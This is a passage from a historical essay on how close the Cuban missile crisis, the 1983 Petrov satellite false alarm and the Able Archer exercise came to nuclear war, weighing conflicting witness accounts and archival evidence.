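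Trachtenberg's *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985) examined whether this imbalance mattered. He found no evidence that Kennedy's advisers took a hard line because they had counted warheads. But he saw no Soviet alert comparable to the American one, and suggested that Soviet leaders held back because visible preparations might have provoked an American first strike. He wrote before the Soviet archives opened, so he had to infer Soviet motives from behavior. Malinovsky's advice to the Presidium, made public later, supports his interpretation.

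In Cuba, vulnerability discouraged attack, contrary to the usual prediction. A Soviet first strike could not have disarmed the United States, so Khrushchev had almost nothing to gain by moving first, and appearing ready to do so was dangerous. American forces did not relax their alert quickly. In Riley's *Telegram 7065 from JCS to CINCLANT, CINCONAD, and CINCSAC, October 28* (1962), the Joint Chiefs warned commanders that Khrushchev's latest proposal might be an insincere attempt to gain time.

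### Officers without orders

On 27 October a Soviet antiaircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals had given the order after failing to reach Pliyev. They expected an American attack and feared that the plane was photographing targets for the bombers, so they had some reason to shoot before it got away. Malinovsky rebuked Pliyev for haste. On 28 October, after forbidding the use of antiaircraft missiles, he also ordered Pliyev to ground his fighters to avoid clashes with American reconnaissance planes.

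Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American planes would attack the site responsible. Bundy and Blight's *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (1987) covers the meetings at which Kennedy postponed the attack to wait for Khrushchev's answer and see whether the Soviets fired on American planes the next day. He lost little by waiting, since he could still attack the antiaircraft sites later.

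The same day, another U-2, collecting air samples near Alaska, strayed over Siberia. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on the 28th that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. This was Schelling's problem of telling a seagull from a bomber, at a time when both sides had reason to accept weaker evidence of an attack.

The best-known incident of that day took place on B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that had sailed for Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. American destroyers had surrounded it and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Its batteries were almost empty, and its crew could not contact Moscow.

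*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* gives the most dramatic version. Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team aboard, remembered temperatures above 45°C and men fainting from the bad air. After an especially violent explosion, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to ready it, shouting that war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

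In a 1997 talk published in English by the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. He described American planes flying 20 to 30 meters overhead with searchlights on and guns firing. A captain blinded by all this, he said, could have ordered an emergency dive without finding out whether the planes were shooting at him. Arkhipov did not say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo, and he did not mention his own role.

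Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave more details in 2012. He said Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment blocked the way down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. In Ketov's account, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Ketov was not aboard, and the two B-59 officers who later supported this account were not on the conning tower. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident. The witnesses disagree about whether Savitsky gave the order before or after surfacing, whether the torpedo officer received it, and how much Arkhipov did to stop him. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) repeats the popular claim that the launch needed Arkhipov's consent, but Orlov's account describes only a consultation.

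Orlov and Ketov do agree that Savitsky thought war might have begun. If he did, he came close to retaliating for what he took to be an attack, rather than preempting one. He was also about to lose his weapon, which could have pushed him to use it. But the words Orlov remembered, "We will die, but we will sink them all", sound more like anger and pride than a calculation of advantage.

### Restraint or luck?

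Martin Sherwin, in *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), credits luck more than leadership for the peaceful outcome, and B-59 is one of his main examples. Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021) describes a series of misjudgments by both governments, but Plokhy also thinks the two leaders' fear of nuclear war helped them stop.

The orders from Moscow and Washington are good evidence that both leaders showed restraint. Their weapons were vulnerable, and they responded by tightening control over them. But orders could not reach a submarine that was out of contact, and Savitsky's decision depended on who happened to be standing near him.

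Moscow's ban on using tactical nuclear weapons was also never tested by an American invasion, which Soviet planners had sent the weapons to counter. On 21 October the White House had told the armed services to cut the preparation time for an invasion from seven days to five. American troops would have faced an army with 98 tactical warheads that they did not know about. For the ban to hold, Pliyev's officers would have had to keep obeying the telegram of 27 October while losing both the battle and the weapons.

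## How close did the Able Archer exercise and the Petrov alarm come to nuclear war in 1983?

Relations between Washington and Moscow in 1983 were probably the worst they had been since the Cuban Missile Crisis, though neither of that year's alarms grew out of a similar confrontation. In March President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a program to build missile defenses. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard after it strayed into Soviet airspace.

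Soviet specialists worried particularly about the Pershing II, an American missile that NATO planned to station in West Germany from late 1983. One of them put its flight time at five to six minutes, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House. A missile that fast might destroy the Soviet high command before it could order a reply. Yurii Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, had earlier worried about a Western first strike. But *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, reports that in 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was unwilling to start one.

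### The alarm of 26 September

Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the officer in charge of a missile-warning bunker south of Moscow when the alarm sounded soon after midnight (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The bunker, Serpukhov-15, received data from the Oko satellites. Seven of them were working that month, and the system had formally entered service only the previous December (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

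The satellites could detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles almost immediately after launch. Ground radars, the other half of the warning system, could not detect a missile until it came over the horizon many minutes later. A computer analyzed the satellite data and determined whether to sound the alarm. The officers on duty could also look at the picture from the sensors.

The computer reported one launch from the United States and four more within minutes. Its "missile attack" warning went automatically to the command post above Petrov's. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they could see no missiles in the picture. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

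By his own account, Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension, expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles, and knew that the system was new and had raised false alarms before. Physics Today notes that the radars showed nothing unusual, though they could not have ruled out an attack in the first few minutes. An official commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting, apparently sunlight reflected from clouds.

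Some invented numbers show why Petrov's first reason was a good one. Suppose that on an ordinary night the chance of an American attack is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the satellites never miss a real attack. If the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 1 percent. In a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100, the chance that the alarm is real rises to about 91 percent. Petrov could distrust the computer partly because nobody expected a war that week. An officer would have found the same false alarm much harder to dismiss in a crisis like that of October 1962.

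General Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, published a different version in 1993. According to Miles's summary, the satellites indicated a "mass launch", Petrov made an "immediate" decision to dismiss it, and the General Staff accepted his judgment straightaway. Petrov remembered a handful of missiles and a series of checks. If the computer had reported a massive attack, he would have lacked one of his best reasons to doubt the alarm. Podvig follows Petrov on these points, and Petrov was the one in the room. But both men were speaking from memory, and almost no documents on Soviet false alarms are available to check their accounts.

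### What if Petrov had called the alarm real?

Press accounts such as Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) suggest that Petrov may have saved the world. This assumes that Soviet leaders were ready to launch on warning, before any American missile had landed, but Podvig argues that they were not.

Petrov probably could not have kept the alarm from the General Staff, because it seems to have gone up the whole chain of command automatically. At most, he could have told his superiors that he believed it. Officers at the headquarters of the early-warning army and the Air Defense Forces would then have made their own assessments. If the General Staff still took the alarm seriously, its duty officer would have arranged a conference call that probably had to include Andropov, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

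Those three could have sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command would have connected the links they needed to receive one, but it would not have ordered them to fire. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. There would have been no explosions, and the radars would have found no incoming missiles.

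The Soviet Union could wait because it had planned for its forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack. According to one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet strategic forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure.

Earlier errors support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program while showing the system to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a false alarm of a missile attack from China, which the early-warning army canceled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody started the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

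A launch that night was very unlikely but perhaps not impossible. CIA analysts believed that Soviet doctrine included launch on warning, and Podvig accepts that this was technically possible. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), he had called the American and Russian satellites vital to a launch-on-warning capability. The conference call might also have gone badly, since Andropov's kidneys failed in late September. But a launch would have been retaliation rather than preemption, so the case provides little evidence about whether fear of an enemy's next move drives leaders to strike.

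Miles argues that officers who lived in fear of a surprise attack would have challenged Petrov's judgment, whereas the General Staff readily accepted it. The political scientist Joseph Torigian, reviewing Miles in *Article Review 1024* (2021), suggests that if Miles is right, we may learn more about crisis stability from the Petrov alarm than from Able Archer. But the officers also distrusted their equipment, and we cannot tell how much of their calm came from that.

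Podvig also argues that operators prevented trouble in these cases by judging whether the computers' reports made political sense instead of just passing them on. But he doubts that people can catch every fault in such a complex automated warning system.

### What NATO rehearsed in November

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced obtaining and passing on permission to use nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany on 4 November and used chemical weapons. NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe.

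Soviet intelligence watched the exercise every year, but NATO changed it in 1983. A British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), describes new procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Preliminary messages also simulated NATO forces moving from normal readiness through several stages of alert. In earlier years, the scenario began with them on general alert.

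Sources give different start dates for the exercise. Miles and the advisory board date it from 7 November, while the British report dates it from 2 November. Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the American air forces in Europe, remembered it starting on the 3rd. The earlier dates may count from the preliminary messages. The difference matters because Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany went on alert on the evening of 2 November, which was either at the start of the exercise or five days before it.

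### The evidence of a scare

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, was the first to describe Able Archer as dangerous. He recalled receiving a telegram on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. He concluded from it that Moscow feared the countdown to nuclear war might have begun. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive.

Gordievsky also revealed RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise attack, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station and others in NATO countries a standing order to look for such preparations. Headquarters estimated that NATO would strike seven to ten days after a preliminary decision, and demanded a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new. The London officers working on RYaN did not believe an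 attack was coming, but they sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow, which could then mistake its own fears for evidence from abroad.

The best evidence of a military reaction is a memorandum that Perroots wrote in January 1989, as he retired from the Defense Intelligence Agency. It appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* (2021). Soviet commanders had ordered each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany to arm one squadron and hold it ready to take off within 30 minutes. Perroots calculated that the order would have put at least 108 aircraft on alert if it applied throughout the country.

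One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to fly without its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading weapons they had never loaded before, "i.e., a warload". *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reported that the fighter-bombers in East Germany had carried nuclear bombs, which goes further than the memorandum. The phrase "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" comes from a separate American intelligence report on the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland, and Perroots did not have that report during the exercise.

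General Billy Minter, the commander of the American air forces in Europe, asked Perroots whether to raise the readiness of their own aircraft. Perroots saw too little evidence for an alert and advised watching the situation, and Minter did not order one. After learning more, Perroots was no longer sure what he would have advised had he known it at the time. He was also unsure how close the two sides had come to war, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

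His memorandum helped prompt the advisory board's 1990 study, for which the board reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. It reported that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and had suspended flights other than intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. It thought some forces were preparing "to preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike, but did not establish which of these very different intentions they had.

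Two American intelligence estimates of 1984 had concluded the opposite, that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The May estimate pointed out that only selected air units had raised their readiness, whereas a government expecting a NATO attack would have alerted far more of its forces. The board mainly criticized the estimates' method. It wanted analysts to estimate both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it, because a real war scare, even if it was the least likely explanation in 1984, was the most dangerous one to dismiss by mistake.

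### The case against a near miss

Miles argues that Gordievsky's story spread through repetition and that Americans mistook their own alarm for evidence of Soviet alarm. Records from the Soviet Union's allies support him on several points. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had not yet been made. RYaN's designers wanted a computer to weigh possible signs of war, such as blood drives, full parking lots at government offices and the mass slaughter of livestock. They did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Soviet leaders were very unlikely to start a nuclear war because of an unfinished research project. But reports from KGB stations could still have frightened headquarters, because they did not depend on the computer.

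Reports from East Germany and Czechoslovakia showed little alarm. East German officers knew the outline of the script in advance and wrote that the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page. But the East German documents date from before the exercise and the Czechoslovak one from 1984, so they are weaker evidence of what anyone felt in early November. Geli Batenin, a Soviet General Staff officer, later offered a better reason for calm at the time, saying that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to release weapons.

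Miles also looked for signs of alarm among Soviet leaders. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but it held none over Able Archer. At its next meeting, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Andropov was too ill to attend, and his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. Several senior officials, including Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, said the exercise never came to their attention.

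Miles's argument from timing is less convincing. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script turned to nuclear weapons, and that frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. But elsewhere in the same article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise from 7 November. The advisory board thought the alert ended by the 11th, and Perroots recalled that on about the 9th, photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on air defense alert in East Germany.

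After the State Department published the Perroots memorandum, Miles (2021) replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. He argued, fairly, that the memorandum did not prove that any aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and that alerting so few units made little sense if Moscow expected nuclear war. He also claimed that Perroots changed his mind because of Gordievsky, not because of new information about Soviet forces, but the memorandum contradicts this. Perroots had found the December 1983 report on Poland ominous, and he spent the next six months warning colleagues about the exercise, well before Gordievsky's reports reached him in 1985. Perroots also noted that Gordievsky had known nothing of the military alert. The two men were therefore describing separate evidence, though neither knew what Soviet leaders intended.

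Torigian accepts Miles's conclusion and warns scholars against using American archives to establish what foreign leaders thought. He adds that an exercise the Soviets recognized as routine is a poor test of whether nuclear deterrence would hold in a real crisis.

History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* summarizes Soviet sources that the National Security Archive has assembled for the opposite view. The defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* on 19 November that NATO exercises were becoming difficult to distinguish from real preparations for aggression, and a General Staff journal repeated the point in February. Ustinov had a propaganda motive, since Moscow was campaigning against the new American missiles. The journal was confidential, but it opened by quoting him. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the missile forces, remembered going on "combat alert" during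 the exercise, but Miles also quotes him saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only exercising. Both accounts can be true if the alert was a precaution. The Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

The alert may also have had causes other than fear. In a reply to Perroots, printed with the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), CIA officials suggested that Andropov might have exaggerated the American threat to win the army's support. The department's historians concluded that the Soviet military had reacted differently to this exercise, but that the available evidence did not make clear why.

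### Doctrine, alert and decision

The official history volume containing those 15 pages on Able Archer disappeared from the State Department's website in 2022 and returned without them in January 2025, The Daily Beast reported. In November 2025, after The Washington Post revealed the deletion, the National Security Archive published copies of the missing pages. A State Department official said that two courts had upheld withholding the information. But the Archive had sued only for the original of Perroots's memorandum, and the appeals court had not addressed the removal of pages already in print.

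The Archive also released a CIA study of how Soviet and allied commanders expected a nuclear war to begin. According to the study, they believed that the first massed strike could decide the war, and their doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". The Pershing II gave them another reason to strike first once they judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. This is clear evidence that Soviet planners saw a first-move advantage, at least in a European war. It can be consistent with Podvig's view that the Soviet Union had neither the means nor a plan to disarm American strategic forces. The CIA analysts admitted that they did not know how much the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent nuclear war and how much Soviet officials had created or used it for their own ends.

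In November 1983 the Soviet Union had a doctrine of preemption, under which commanders would want to strike first if they became convinced that an attack was coming. Some of its air units were on alert, which shortened the time they would need to strike first or retaliate. But a decision to strike also required leaders who were convinced and who gave the order. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack, and none that they discussed making one.

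The most dangerous moment may have been Minter's question to Perroots. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from a stage of alert called State Orange, and NATO was simulating that stage when the Soviets armed their aircraft. If Minter had ordered real American planes armed as well, Soviet observers would have had much better reason to think the exercise was cover for an attack, even though he would have been responding only to a Soviet precaution.
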